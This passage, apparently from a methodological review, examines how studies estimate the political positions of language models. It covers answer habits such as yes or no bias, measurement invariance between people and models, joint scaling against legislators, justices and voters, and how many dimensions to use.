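| Fine-tuned as conservative | 1.66% avoided | 12.56% avoided |

Fine-tuning in either direction, liberal or conservative, removed most of the avoidance. In the second stage, both original models fell between their liberal and conservative versions, and the team described the original models' output as balanced.

The avoidance result is convincing for these two models, and a forced-choice test would have hidden it. The finding about political leaning is much weaker. A model can fall between two deliberately partisan versions of itself and still be well to the left of the average voter, and the study had no human respondents for comparison. ChatGPT 3.5 also took a position on only about eight of the 105 statements in each round, so its estimated leaning depends on which ones it answered. The first stage measures how many statements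 the model avoids, but the second stage drops them without correcting the estimated leaning for their absence.

### How a yes habit can look like ideology

An answer habit is a tendency to say yes, no or the first option regardless of the item's content. Aldahoul and colleagues found an extreme case in the base version of Mistral Nemo, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot. It answered "Support" to every survey question when that option came first and "Oppose" to every question when the order was reversed. They excluded it from their comparison of base and chatbot versions.

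Shuffling the options exposes a preference for the first one, but not a preference for the word "yes". To see what such a preference does, add a habit term γ to the voting formula:

P(yes) = F(βx − α + γ)

Suppose a model's position x is −0.5, which is moderately left, and γ is 1, so it says yes more often than its position warrants. Every item has a cutpoint of 0 and a discrimination of 2 in absolute value. The habit raises the probability of a yes from 27% to 50% on items where yes is the right-wing answer, and from 73% to 88% on items where yes is the left-wing answer. The table gives the position that a program that doesn't account for the habit would estimate from many such items.

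| Items in the questionnaire | Estimated position |
|---|---|
| Yes is always the left-wing answer | −1.00 |
| Yes is always the right-wing answer | 0.00 |
| Half of each | −0.40 |
| True position | −0.50 |

A questionnaire made up mostly of proposals for new social programmes would exaggerate the leftward lean of a model that tends to agree. The same model can look twice as left-wing as it is on one questionnaire and centrist on another.

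Two models showed the opposite habit on Barmettler's referenda. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals (94%), and Mistral's model voted no on 40 (83%). A yes was the progressive choice on 23 proposals and the conservative choice on 17, while the other eight had no clear direction. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral's model rejected 78% and 88%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but with so few proposals the test could have missed a moderate difference.

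Voting no this often makes a model disagree with the Swiss left, whatever the reason for the votes. Barmettler interprets the pattern as aversion to change, which would be a kind of political disposition. But a habit of answering "no" would produce the same votes, because a no in a Swiss referendum nearly always keeps the law as it is. For Mistral's model, this habit seems the more likely explanation. Its yes rate was 17% in German and much higher in Romansh, even with refusals in Romansh counted as noes, whereas a real aversion to change should appear in both languages. For Grok, asking whether to keep the current law would help to distinguish the two explanations.

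### How strong the habits are

Meyer and colleagues measured answer habits in 56 models, using 29 personality and risk-taking instruments that people had also completed. Personality questionnaires often contain reversed items. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is an ordinary item and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. The researchers describe each answer as:

Answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

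In this formula m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ is the trait and b is the habit. The sign k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one, so the trait pushes the two kinds of answer in opposite directions while the habit pushes them in the same direction. Two averages are then enough to separate them:

Trait = m + ½ × (average on ordinary items − average on reversed items)

Habit = ½ × (average on ordinary items + average on reversed items) − m

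For example, a model might average 4.0 on the ordinary items and 3.6 on the reversed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait score would be 3.2, close to the midpoint of 3, and its habit of agreeing would be 0.8. If it were scored on the ordinary items alone, the model would look rather neurotic.

On the main personality test, people who gave high numbers to the ordinary items generally gave low numbers to the reversed ones, but models that gave high numbers to one kind of item also gave them to the other. This habit accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, depending on the trait, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. Without the five models that gave the same number to every item, the range for models would still be about 78–87%.

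The habits also made unreliable tests look reliable. The models' answers were highly consistent on tests with few or no reversed items. Psychologists normally take such consistency as evidence that a test measures something real, but it fell to about zero on balanced tests. Likewise, a model that answers a one-sided political questionnaire consistently may have a strong habit of answering yes or no rather than a strong ideology.

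These percentages may not apply to politics, which the study didn't test. They also describe differences between models, not the size of any lean the models share. If every model had nearly the same trait score, even weak habits would explain most of the remaining differences. Some models favoured high answers and others low ones. Such habits could easily explain why one model looks more left-wing than another, but they less obviously explain why nearly all models land on the left. Proprietary models had weaker habits than open ones on average, but still stronger than the average person's.

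Researchers have long found that survey respondents lean towards agreeing, by an estimated 10% or so. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put thousands of questions about legal texts to five models and concluded that in English the models lean towards "no", whether that word signals agreement or disagreement. In German and Polish, the models showed no clear pattern.

For English, the published counts instead suggest that four of the five models lean toward yes. Anyone who answers yes to "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" should answer no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so half of all answers to the two wordings should be yes. GPT-4o said yes 49% of the time, and the other four models did so 60–65% of the time. Braun had compared the number of noes with how often each model chose the second option in a neutral version of the question. That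 baseline is wrong for the "disagree" wording, where a no corresponds to the first option. The models may also have misinterpreted the double negative, so the excess of yeses may not be a habit.

Huang (2026) used opposite wordings more systematically in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, testing ten recent models on 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" 80% of the time and no to "Do you oppose?" 40% of the time. Both answers endorse the action. The model's stance is 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, and its bias towards "yes" is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, each on a scale from −1 to 1.

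By this measure Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, had a pull of −0.91, almost the largest possible pull towards "no". Huang also varied which option came first, and attributed −0.70 of this to the word itself and −0.21 to its place in the list. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, had a pull of only −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it favoured whichever answer affirmed the question, with a pull of 0.42. A small difference between opposite yes-or-no wordings therefore doesn't prove that a model has no habit of favouring one kind of answer.

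The yes-or-no habit had the strongest effect on dilemmas where the model was almost evenly split between the answers, and no effect where it strongly favored one. This is a problem for ideal-point scaling because the votes that reveal the most about a model's political position are also the ones a habit can most easily change.

### Correcting for the habits

Telling a model to answer without bias apparently isn't enough to make its survey answers match those of real people. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in a workplace survey as if they were particular Lithuanian employees, and this explicit instruction did not close the gap between the models' answers and real ones.

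A better remedy is to balance the items so that yes is the left-wing answer on about half of them. Wachter and colleagues scored agreement as left-leaning on 53 statements and as right-leaning on 52. Such a balance depends on judging each statement's direction correctly, but they scored agreement that migrants should be grateful to be allowed to stay as left-leaning, and agreement that government should ensure similar economic opportunities for everyone as right-leaning. Estimating directions from the votes of people with known politics works better.

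Researchers can also ask each question in its original and reversed forms and average the results. This is easy with survey statements but harder with bills, because reversing a bill's content creates a different bill. For bills, researchers can still ask whether the model would vote to reject the bill. It is also useful to vary the labels and their order. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers.

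A balanced questionnaire keeps a yes-or-no habit from being mistaken for a political lean, but it can make a partisan model with that habit look moderate. In the example above, the balanced questionnaire gave an estimate of −0.40 instead of −0.50. If the habit were four times as strong, the estimate would be −0.04. Protest votes have a similar effect, which Seo and colleagues also reproduced in simulated legislatures.

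Estimating γ for each respondent along with x removes this distortion, and in the example it recovers the true position of −0.50. The model can separate γ from x only if yes is the left-wing answer to some items and the right-wing answer to others. When yes is always the right-wing answer and every item has a discrimination of 2, a habit of 1 has exactly the same effect as a move of 0.5 to the right. The principal components method described earlier corrects for the habit more roughly, by subtracting each legislator's overall tendency to vote yes. Neither Aldahoul and colleagues nor Wachter and colleagues included a habit term in their item response models.

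As an alternative to fixed answers, Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the responses independently. Both classifiers found a clear decision in about 97.5% of the responses, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. The resulting stances closely matched those from the balanced yes-or-no questions. The contrast with ChatGPT 3.5, which often avoided choosing, suggests that free answers work well when a model is willing to choose. Models may be less willing to do so on political questions than on Huang's dilemmas.

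If a model's votes barely depend on its political position, no correction can recover that position from them. Grok votes yes about 6% of the time. At that rate, a typical vote carries only about a quarter as much information as a vote on an equally discriminating item where the model is equally likely to vote yes or no. Grok's 48 votes would then locate it about as precisely as 11 votes on such items.

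## Placing models and people on one scale

Even a complete and well-balanced set of answers shows a respondent's position only relative to the other respondents. To say that a model resembles a moderate Democrat, researchers need a scale that includes both models and Democrats, and the way they build it can change the result. For example, the same language models look moderate when compared with members of Congress but like strong Democrats when compared with ordinary voters.

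### Anchors and bridges

Aldahoul and colleagues fixed Scalia and Ginsburg on opposite sides of their Supreme Court scale, which settled which end was conservative, but the scale's unit came mostly from the program's prior. If the direction isn't fixed, a scale can come out reversed. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) estimated several attitude scales from surveys around the world, then estimated each one again within five regions. Four of the 20 regional scales came out reversed, so the same questions seemed to work in opposite ways in different regions until the researchers flipped those scales.

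Pinning a few legislators to fixed positions on each scale is not enough to compare scales built from different votes. *Explaining Differences in Voting Patterns Across Voting Domains Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2023) discusses legislators who cast both procedural votes and votes on final passage. Comparing their positions on the two scales requires an assumption about whether the pinned legislators hold the same position in both kinds of vote. Those assumed to do so are called bridges. Party leaders are natural candidates, but researchers often most want to study their behaviour, and treating them as bridges rules out any difference in their positions between the two kinds of vote.

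Researchers can also use the votes to help identify the bridges. *Assessing differences in legislators' revealed preferences* (2016) re-examined the Senate before and after Jeffords left the Republican Party. Clinton and colleagues had set the average senator to zero in both periods. The later analysis instead assumed only that some senators had not moved, and used those senators to connect the two scales.

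Shared questions can also place different groups on one scale. Boris Shor and Nolan McCarty (2011) compared American state legislatures, which vote on different bills, using a questionnaire that many state legislators and members of Congress had answered. *Using Joint Scaling Methods to Study Ideology and Representation* placed 11,245 survey respondents from 18 Latin American countries on one scale using their ratings of leaders known across the region, such as Fidel Castro, Hugo Chávez and Barack Obama.

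Language models can answer the same items as people, so researchers usually use these shared items to link the two groups. Suppose researchers estimate one scale from legislators alone and another from language models alone, and both groups voted on the same four bills. On each bill, yes is the conservative vote.

| Bill | Cutpoint among legislators | Cutpoint among models | Models' cutpoint, converted |
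|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0.00 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

Bills A, B and C all fit one conversion rule, which is to double the score on the models' scale and subtract 1. A language model at 0.3 on the models' scale is therefore at −0.4 on the legislators' scale. Bill D doesn't fit, because models switch to yes a full unit further left than legislators do. If the researchers had used only A and D as bridges, the rule would have been to multiply by 6 and subtract 1, and the same language model would have been at 0.8, on the right instead of the centre-left.

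### Joint scaling and projection

Joint scaling puts people and models in one table and estimates a single set of cutpoints and discriminations from everyone's answers. Projection estimates the cutpoints and discriminations from people's answers alone, then holds them fixed and finds the position that best fits each model's answers. The earlier example with five votes was a projection because it took the cutpoints as known.

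Under projection, adding a model doesn't change the position of any person or other model, and the axis keeps the meaning it has for people. But projection gives every model a position on that axis, even if the axis explains almost nothing about how the model answers.

Under joint scaling, the models' answers help determine the axis. This uses more data, and a Bayesian program can carry the uncertainty about the items through to the positions. But the largest group has the most influence on the axis. If most respondents are models and they differ mainly in how often they say yes, the axis may separate respondents who tend to say yes from those who tend to say no.

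Aldahoul and colleagues used projection to compare three models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. They built the scale from survey respondents only, and the average strong Democrat scored −3.06 in 2022. Before the training, two of the models were within about a point of respondents who identified with neither party, and the third, Llama 3.1 70B, was at −1.73. Afterwards, all three were around −2.75. The scale was fixed, so the shift can't come from a change in the axis. The starting positions are less certain because two of the three models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers before the training, which may reflect guessing more than centrist views.

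### The dispute over citizens and legislators

Political scientists faced the same problem when they tried to measure how well legislators represent voters. In 1963 Warren Miller and Donald Stokes correlated the policy positions of members of Congress with those of their constituents. Christopher Achen objected in 1978 that a correlation doesn't show closeness. If every member stood two units to the right of their district's voters, the correlation would be perfect even though every district would be badly represented.

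Joint scaling seemed to solve the problem of placing different groups on one scale. Joseph Bafumi and Michael Herron (2010) scaled survey respondents together with members of Congress, using survey questions about bills that Congress had voted on. They found that members were generally more extreme than the people they represented.

Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013), in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, concluded that joint scaling was not a sufficient solution. Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, examined how much such estimates depend on modelling assumptions and the choice of data. Joint scaling is difficult because a shared table produces comparable positions only if the items work in the same way for both groups.

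The comparison can fail when items have different discriminations for different groups. Suppose every item has a cutpoint of 0 and a discrimination of 3 for legislators, who know the bills and have party leaders to guide them, but only 0.5 for citizens, who follow Congress less closely. A legislator at 1 would vote yes 95% of the time, while a citizen at the same position would do so 62% of the time.

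- If the program applies the citizens' discrimination to everyone, it has to place the legislator at 6 to explain the 95%.
- If it applies the legislators' discrimination to everyone, it places the citizen at 0.17.

Either way, the legislator looks six times as extreme as a citizen who holds the same position. Bafumi and Herron may still have been right about Congress, but noisier answers from citizens would produce a similar gap even if legislators were no more extreme than citizens.

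According to Walder (2024), in *On the same space?*, researchers often measure the ideology of voters and politicians with indicators that don't correlate with each other. Using separate measures for the two groups therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

Like a citizen, a language model that reads a short description of a bill may have a definite political lean and still vote erratically, because the description doesn't show who supports the bill or what is at stake. On a scale built from legislators' votes, such a model would look moderate.

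### Measurement invariance

The condition behind this dispute is measurement invariance, which requires an item to relate to the underlying position in the same way for different groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the standard formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the underlying trait, g is the group and F is the distribution of the answers. For a given trait value, the distribution of answers should not depend on the group. If a senator and a language model are both at −0.3, they should be equally likely to vote yes on any given bill.

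In the voting formula, this means each item has the same α and the same discrimination β for people and models. A weaker version requires only β to match. That isn't enough to tell which group is further left, because a difference in α, such as a habit of answering yes, shifts one group's answers towards yes or no.

Psychometricians call it differential item functioning when an item works differently for different groups. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, explain that separating this from a real difference between groups always requires an assumption, usually that certain items work the same way for everyone. In the example with four bills, Bill D stood out because the other three agreed. If the cutpoints of all four bills had been half a unit further left for models, no bill would have stood out, because the votes would look exactly as they would if every model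 were half a unit further right. Wallin and Huang list among the field's open problems the case where most items work differently across groups and no items can be trusted to work the same way.

There are good reasons to doubt that invariance holds for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reviews studies that gave models human personality questionnaires. The questions did not group into the traits they measure in people, even when the models' answers were highly consistent. Political questions may transfer better, since much of the text that models learn from groups opinions by party, but this is an untested guess.

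### How to test it for models

Researchers can test invariance in several ways, none of which requires knowing the model's true position.

1. They can estimate the discriminations separately from people and from models, align the directions, and correlate the two sets. The 141-country study did this for regions of the world. Most of the comparisons needed only a check for mirror images, but on social liberalism the discriminations from the Middle East and North Africa correlated at −0.05 with those from the full sample. The questions had essentially no common structure there, and flipping the scale could not help.
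2. They can compare each item's actual votes with the votes that the human scale predicts. If an item has a cutpoint of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, a respondent at −0.3 should vote yes about 17% of the time. Of 40 models near that position, about seven should vote yes. If 24 do, the item probably means something different to them.
3. They can place a single model using half of the items and predict its votes on the other half. If the predictions are much worse than they are for people at the same position, the human axis describes that model badly.
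4. They can drop the suspicious items, place the models again, and see how far they move.

The main obstacle is the number of models. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what the population of language models is or what would count as a representative sample of it. Many models share a developer or are derived from the same original, so 40 models don't provide 40 independent observations. The 17% calculation would therefore overstate the evidence against an item if most of the 24 were closely related.

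Running each model many times doesn't solve this. Contreras asked 25 models every question 30 times, but weighted the answers so that each model counted once. He also repeated the analysis, leaving out one developer's models each time. The results mostly held, but one of the five traits changed substantially when he removed OpenAI's four models. A study of political positions could run the same check.

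One advantage of models over people is that researchers can experiment on them. For example, they could instruct a model to vote like a senator whose position is known and check whether the scale places the model at that position. A match would show that a model's answers to the items can contain political information, but not that its ordinary answers do.

Neither Aldahoul and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report a test of invariance between people and models.

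### Beside legislators, justices and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues queried 43 models and compared most of them with three groups of Americans. All three main comparisons used joint scaling, but the ratio of people to models varied greatly.

| | Legislators | Justices | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,327 | 16 | 60,000 |
| Models | 42 | 40 | 41 |
| Items | 1,221 bills | 1,749 cases | 46 survey questions |
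| Models' share of respondents | 3% | 71% | 0.07% |
| Method | W-NOMINATE | Bayesian item response model | Principal components |
| Where the models fall | Mostly between the parties | Left of Roberts and Kennedy | All on the Democratic side |

The legislators served in the House or the Senate between 2007 and 2026. On the main dimension, which largely separates the parties, GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B and GPT 5.4 were among the most conservative models, and Llama 3.2 1B, Phi 3.5 MoE and Calme 3.3 3B among the most liberal. The same models appeared more liberal on a second dimension.

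Legislators are 97% of the respondents here, so the main axis is probably close to the one that Congress alone would produce. The models act as bridges between the ten Congresses because every model votes on bills from all of them. A model with fixed weights stays the same whether it votes on a bill from 2007 or one from 2025, which makes it an unusually stable bridge. However, it works as a bridge only if its votes reflect the same political position in both cases.

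The models came out much further left on the survey. Its single dimension accounted for 32% of the variation in the answers. The average strong Democrat scored −3 and the average strong Republican about +4.2. GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B and Gemma 27B were considerably more liberal than the average strong Democrat. Even the most conservative models (including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Phi 3.5 MoE) were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. With 60,000 voters and 41 models, the models had almost no influence on the axis, so this joint scaling in effect projected them onto the voters' axis.

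The difference may come from the people the models are compared with. Members of Congress are highly polarised, so a model can look moderate by falling in the wide space between the parties. Ordinary voters have more mixed views, so a model with consistently liberal answers stands out.

The change in reference group can't fully explain why the models' positions differ between the two scales. If both scales measured the same thing, changing the reference group could shift or stretch the models' positions, but apart from random error it couldn't change their order. But GLM 5 Turbo moved from the conservative end on bills to the liberal end on the survey, and Phi 3.5 MoE moved in the opposite direction.

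GLM 5 Turbo's scores may depend on unreliable answers, which weakens the case for using it as evidence that the two scales measure partly different things. When the researchers reworded the survey prompt, the model gave a usable answer under both the old and the new wording for only 19% of the questions on average. When they dropped the instruction to pretend to be a voter, the figure was zero. Phi 3.5 MoE's reversal is better evidence, because that model gave usable answers under both wordings for 89% of the questions.

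Llama 3.2 1B's answers to the bills placed it at the liberal end of the congressional scale, among the most liberal models, but this position is probably also weak evidence of its politics. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, the model's answers to bills from one recent Congress agreed across orderings no better than chance. A simpler comparison, which counted agreement with each party's members in that Congress, found it to be one of the two most Republican-leaning models.

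The survey result is easier to interpret than the congressional one because voters define the axis and the questions state plainly what the respondent would be supporting. The congressional result could mean that the models are moderate on real legislation, or that they vote less predictably than legislators do, which pulls their estimated positions towards the middle, as in the example with citizens. Aldahoul and colleagues note that the text of a bill or a case rarely makes clear which side is liberal.

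A better test would hold the questions constant. The Cooperative Election Study, which supplied the survey data, includes questions about bills that Congress has voted on. Researchers could give models those bills in both the congressional and the survey wording, with the same assigned role. If a model still looked moderate beside legislators and liberal beside voters, the difference would probably come from the reference group, but if its votes changed with the wording, the items would be the likely cause.

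### When the models outnumber the justices

In the Supreme Court comparison, most of the data came from the models. No more than nine justices vote on a case, and 305 of the 1,749 cases had no recorded votes by individual justices. The justices therefore cast at most about 13,000 votes, while the models could give up to 70,000 answers. In the 305 cases without recorded votes, only the models' answers could determine the cutpoint and discrimination.

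The 56 respondents in the table form 1,540 pairs, of which 780 are pairs of models and only 120 are pairs of justices. A program that looks for the axis that best explains who agrees with whom can therefore improve its fit much more by explaining disagreements among models than by explaining those among justices.

Pinning Scalia and Ginsburg to opposite sides of the scale doesn't correct this. Suppose the models differ mainly in how often they choose the side listed first, and Scalia happened to agree with that side slightly more often than Ginsburg did. The scale could then measure the preference for the first-listed side and still place Scalia and Ginsburg correctly.

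The results suggest that the axis retains much of its political meaning. Scalia, Thomas and Alito are at the conservative end, and the justices appointed by Democrats are at the liberal end. David Souter and John Paul Stevens, who were appointed by Republican presidents but usually voted with the liberals, are among the liberals. An axis that measured only a preference for the first option would be unlikely to reproduce this pattern.

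Oddly, however, Anthony Kennedy, who often cast the deciding vote until he retired in 2018, is to the right of Neil Gorsuch, whom observers usually regard as more conservative. The models may have contributed to this because they all answered cases from both men's time on the Court, which helps link the earlier cases to the later ones. The newer justices' shorter records could also explain it, since the prior pulls positions closer to zero when there are fewer votes.

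Every model shown on the chart is to the left of Roberts and Kennedy. GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, Nemotron 3 120B and GPT 5.4 Mini are closest to the centre, while Calme 3.3 3B, Phi 3.5 Mini and two small Llama models (3.1 8B and 3.2 1B) are further left than Ketanji Brown Jackson. The chart omits eight models that answered "Neither" in more than half of the cases, although the program included them when it estimated the scale.

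The models' order on cases looks more like their order on bills than their order on the survey. GLM 5 Turbo and Qwen 3.5 35B are among the most conservative models on both bills and cases, and Llama 3.2 1B and Calme 3.3 3B are among the most liberal on both. Nemotron 3 120B, by contrast, was among the most liberal on the survey. Bills and cases may reveal a political difference that the survey doesn't measure. But several of the models at the liberal end are very small, so the order may partly reflect how well a model can process long or obscure descriptions.

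Simple agreement rates show a smaller partisan gap. Most models agreed about equally often with Republican and Democratic appointees, partly because the Court decides many cases unanimously or nearly so.

The researchers could use projection to check whether the models had changed the axis. They would use only the justices' votes to estimate the parameters of the 1,444 cases with recorded votes, then place the models on that scale. These estimates would be less certain because each case has at most nine votes. Alternatively, the researchers could keep the joint table and reduce each model's weight so that all 40 together count as much as one justice.

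### Three European parliaments

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by letting only parties define the scale. They took its direction and unit from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties. One rating runs from economic left to right, and the other is a cultural rating from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist.

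For each party, the researchers record a vote for a motion as 1 and a vote against as −1, with 0 for abstentions in Spain. They then use partial least squares, which finds weighted totals of these votes that vary as closely as possible with the experts' ratings and converts the totals into predicted ratings by regression. They apply the same weights and regression to each model's votes. Principal components analysis, by contrast, summarises the votes without using the ratings.

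To check the map, the team left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from its votes. The predictions accounted for roughly 81–97% of the variation in the ratings. The map therefore works well for parties, even with only 15 in the Netherlands, nine in Norway and ten in Spain. A different regression method placed the models in nearly the same positions.

The results differed somewhat between countries. In the Netherlands, on scales from 0 to 10, the models scored about 4–6 on the economic axis and 5–6 on the cultural axis. GroenLinks-PvdA, the Party for the Animals, Volt and D66 scored about 1–2 on the cultural axis. In Norway, the models were closer to Labour and the parties to its left. In Spain, they formed a nearly straight diagonal line, closest to the Socialists and two Catalan parties, ERC and Junts.

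Ranking parties by their plain agreement with the models gave a clearer order, and agreement was higher with the left in all three countries. The closest matches included the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals in the Netherlands, and the Red Party, the Socialist Left and the Greens in Norway. Agreement was lowest with the Dutch far-right parties PVV and Forum for Democracy, Norway's Conservatives and Progress Party, and Spain's conservative PP and far-right Vox.

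A small example shows how a model can agree most with the left and still land near the middle of the map. Suppose two progressive parties have a cultural rating of 2 and two traditional parties have a rating of 8. The two sides oppose each other on all 100 motions, half of which the progressives support. The method then reduces to:

Predicted rating = 5 + 3 × (share of votes with the traditional side − share with the progressive side)

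| Respondent | Votes with progressives | Votes with traditionalists | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A progressive party | 100% | 0% | 2.0 |
| A model with a clear progressive lean | 70% | 30% | 3.8 |
| A model with a slight progressive lean | 55% | 45% | 4.7 |
| A model that tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 5.0 |
| A model that always votes "for" | 50% | 50% | 5.0 |
| A traditional party | 0% | 100% | 8.0 |

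The model with 55% agreement is closer to the progressives in an agreement table, but on the map it is almost exactly in the centre. The coin-tosser and the model that always votes "for" are also placed there, although neither has a moderate position on anything. Votes that follow no party's pattern cancel out in the weighted total, so the prediction ends up near the average party.

With real data the centre is less exact, because the motions aren't perfectly balanced. A model that always votes "for" would agree most with whichever parties support the most motions. If those were left-wing parties, the model would appear to lean left in the agreement table too.

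The calculation would thus give the Dutch scores of 5–6 both to models whose votes contained almost no information about culture and to real cultural moderates. The straight line in Spain is also ambiguous. Models with the same lean but different amounts of noise would spread out along a line from the centre. A line would also appear if both ratings were predicted mostly from a single weighted total, because they would then move together.

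The team's measure of certainty rules out random answering for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which nearly always gave one of the two answers a probability close to 1. Llama 2 was much less certain, especially on the Dutch and Spanish motions. Even a completely certain model can still be biased toward answering yes.

Two further checks would help to separate moderation from noise. Researchers could add artificial respondents to the map, such as one that votes at random and one that always votes "for", and see whether the real models land in a different place. They could also measure how well the weighted totals reconstruct each model's individual votes. If the totals reconstruct a model's votes about as well as a centre party's, there is better reason to place the model beside that party.

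The models are also old. Besides the two from OpenAI, the study tested open models such as Mistral-7B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B, and one Norwegian and one Spanish model. These are small systems, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may interpret parliamentary motions more reliably. If so, their votes should follow the parties' patterns more closely, and a position near the centre would be better evidence of moderation. Researchers could test this with relatively little work by reusing the motions and party votes to place current models on the same map.

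## How many dimensions are needed

Chen and colleagues mapped the three parliaments in two dimensions because the expert survey they used rates parties on two. Aldahoul and colleagues used two dimensions for legislators but only one for justices and voters. The number of dimensions is partly the researcher's choice, and it can change the result. In the congressional scaling, most language models look moderate on the main dimension, but Aldahoul and colleagues describe the same models as very liberal on the second.

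### Choosing the number

The simplest guide is the share of the variation in the answers that each dimension accounts for. The 32% that one component accounts for in the American survey may sound low, but if the 46 questions were unrelated, a component would account for only about 2%. It is also compatible with a single underlying dimension. If every pair of k questions has the same correlation r, then:

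Share of the first component = [1 + (k − 1)r]/k

The first component would explain 32% of the variance in 46 questions if every pair of questions had a correlation of about 0.30. Each of the other 45 components would then explain only 1.5%, and there would be no reason to add a second dimension. The remaining 68% would be noise and opinions about particular questions. But the first component could also explain 32% when a second explains 15%, so researchers need to look at the later components too.

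Barmettler kept two components for the Swiss parliament, which account for 66.8% of the variation in 184 members' answers to 67 questions. The main component puts the six parties in their usual order from left to right, except that two neighbouring parties are swapped. The Swiss and American percentages are not directly comparable, because the Swiss figure covers two components and the American figure covers one, and the Swiss questions allowed four answers instead of two. The difference in respondents probably matters most, because politicians tend to answer as their party does. Members of the same Swiss party averaged 88.6% on Barmettler's score for agreement with each other.

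For roll calls, researchers usually count correctly predicted votes. The raw percentage is flattering, because many votes are lopsided and guessing the majority side already gets most of them right. The standard measure, aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE), therefore counts only the improvement on that guess:

APRE = (total minority votes − total prediction errors)/total minority votes

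Suppose 100 senators vote 60–40 on one bill and 95–5 on another. Guessing the majority side gives 45 errors in 200 votes, which is 77.5% correct. A one-dimensional model that makes 14 errors is 93% correct. It makes 31 fewer errors than guessing the majority, so its aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE) is 31/45, or 0.69. If a second dimension reduces the errors to 11, the APRE rises to 0.76. Researchers typically stop adding dimensions when the gain becomes negligible. In *Polarization and Ideology*, Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) calculated these gains for the US Senate from 1945 to 2010, and by the end of that period a second dimension added practically nothing.

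Both measures test a model on the data used to fit it, and extra dimensions nearly always improve that fit, even when they capture only noise. A stricter test is to hide some of the answers, estimate the positions from the rest, and predict the hidden ones. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, did this for Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which users rate each other's fact-checking notes. X places each rater on a single line. They fitted 212.9 million ratings and held out a further 2%. A second dimension improved the predictions, while a third added little.

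Their fit had two axes of almost equal size, but they did not treat this as evidence that the second was real, because accounting for a large share of the variation doesn't by itself show that an extra axis is real. They also estimated a second dimension without any notes about COVID or Ukraine, and it still predicted how people rated those notes, so it reflects more than the notes' topics.

If researchers hide GPT-4o mini's answer to a question but keep GPT-4o's, the program may predict the hidden answer well only because the two models are closely related. Researchers could avoid this by hiding the answers of the whole model family to that question.

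### How party discipline hides dimensions

A one-dimensional model can fit votes well even when legislators disagree about more than one thing. Aldrich and colleagues simulated legislatures whose members had between one and 15 separate dimensions of preference, then scaled the resulting votes. When the two parties were far enough apart on even a few dimensions, the results pointed to one or two dimensions, whatever the true number was.

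A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that on each of 15 issues, Democrats average −1 and Republicans +1, and the members of each party vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.3. Within a party, a member's positions on different issues are unrelated. Across the whole legislature, any two issues correlate at 1/(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.92, because positions on both depend on party. By the earlier formula, the first component accounts for 92% of the variation across the legislature, whereas within a single party each of the 15 components would account for only about 7%.

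For this reason, Aldrich and colleagues recommend scaling each party separately. When they did so for the postwar Senate, the evidence for a small number of dimensions became much weaker. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* similarly reports that votes pooled over a whole Congress look one-dimensional, but votes on most major bills and within most policy areas do not.

The meaning of the main axis also changes as the parties' disagreements change. Civil rights and abortion, which once cut across the axis, now line up with it. An analysis from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2013) found that votes on education used to divide the parties very little, but in a later period the average education vote set at least half of one party against at least half of the other. A one-dimensional result can come from legislators who have coherent ideologies or who simply vote with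 their party, and it is impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

Suppose a language model, which belongs to no party, stands at −1 on economic policy and +1 on immigration in the example above. It is at 0, the middle, on an axis that averages the two issues, but nearly five standard deviations from the average legislator on an axis that measures the difference between them. The model is not a centrist, as the second axis shows. But legislators' votes provide little information about that axis, because hardly any legislator combines positions in this way.

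### Axes that the authors of a questionnaire choose

The Political Compass has two axes because its designers chose two. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* describes the test's statements as covering six thematic areas, which the scoring reduces to two positions. An advantage of choosing the axes in advance is that they keep their names and contents when the parties change their positions. But the scoring produces an economic score even if people's answers to the economic statements are unrelated to each other.

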